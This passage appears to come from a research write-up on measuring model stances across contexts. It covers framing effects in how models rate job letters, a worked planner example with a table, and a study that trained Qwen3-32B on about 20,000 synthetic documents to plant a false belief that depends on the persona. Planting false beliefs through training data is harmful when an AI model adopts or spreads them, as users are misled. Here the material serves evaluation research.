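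A model's behaviour in a single task also depends on how the task is set up. Khan and colleagues had models compare 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring an explanation before the rating significantly changed the average preference on three of the six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the preference on three. Some of the effect of role may be reasonable, since an applicant and a manager can want different things from a letter. But a researcher who used only one version of the task could by chance find a strong or a weak link between the score and behaviour.

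### A stance that depends on the context

A score from an ordinary chat may fail to predict the model's behaviour in a planning task because the score has little to do with planning decisions, or because the model takes a different stance when it works as a planner. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* gives an example of a trained answer that depends on the role. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believes a certain claim. One harmless example was a claim about lipoic acid and an enzyme. The model usually adopted the false claim more when its system prompt called it Qwen3, or asked it to role-play Qwen3, than when the prompt called it Claude or was absent. The effect was much smaller for false claims that could harm the user. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training on them,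 the model described Qwen3 as holding the false belief but did not adopt it.

The pattern had exceptions, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, for which the Claude prompt worked as well as the Qwen3 prompt. The researchers also point out that the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to answer as Qwen3 would. Whatever the reason, a score that is accurate under one system prompt could be wrong under another.

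To find out why a prediction failed, the researcher has to measure the score in the same context as the behaviour. In the invented example, a read-only probe can add the reversed pair to the planning conversation, with the planner's system prompt in place. The table gives the pro-ban score in both contexts and the share of shopping-street plans that remove cars:

| | Score in ordinary chat | Score as planner | Plans that remove cars |
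|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.60 | 30% |
| After: stance depends on context | 0.85 | 0.60 | 30% |
| After: score does not predict plans | 0.85 | 0.76 | 30% |
| After: both change | 0.85 | 0.76 | 45% |

In the second row, the training changed the model's answers in chat but not its stance as a planner, so the planner's score would predict the unchanged plans. In the third row, the planner's answers about the ban changed but its plans did not, which counts against using the score to predict plans.

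The third row could also occur because the task leaves no room for the stance to affect the plan. If the user's budget rules out new paving and the shops need deliveries all day, even a committed opponent of cars might keep the street open to cars. The researcher can check this with the known-stance prompts. If the share of plans that remove cars stays near 30% whether the planner is told to support the ban or to oppose it, the task cannot reveal a stance and the researcher needs a different one.
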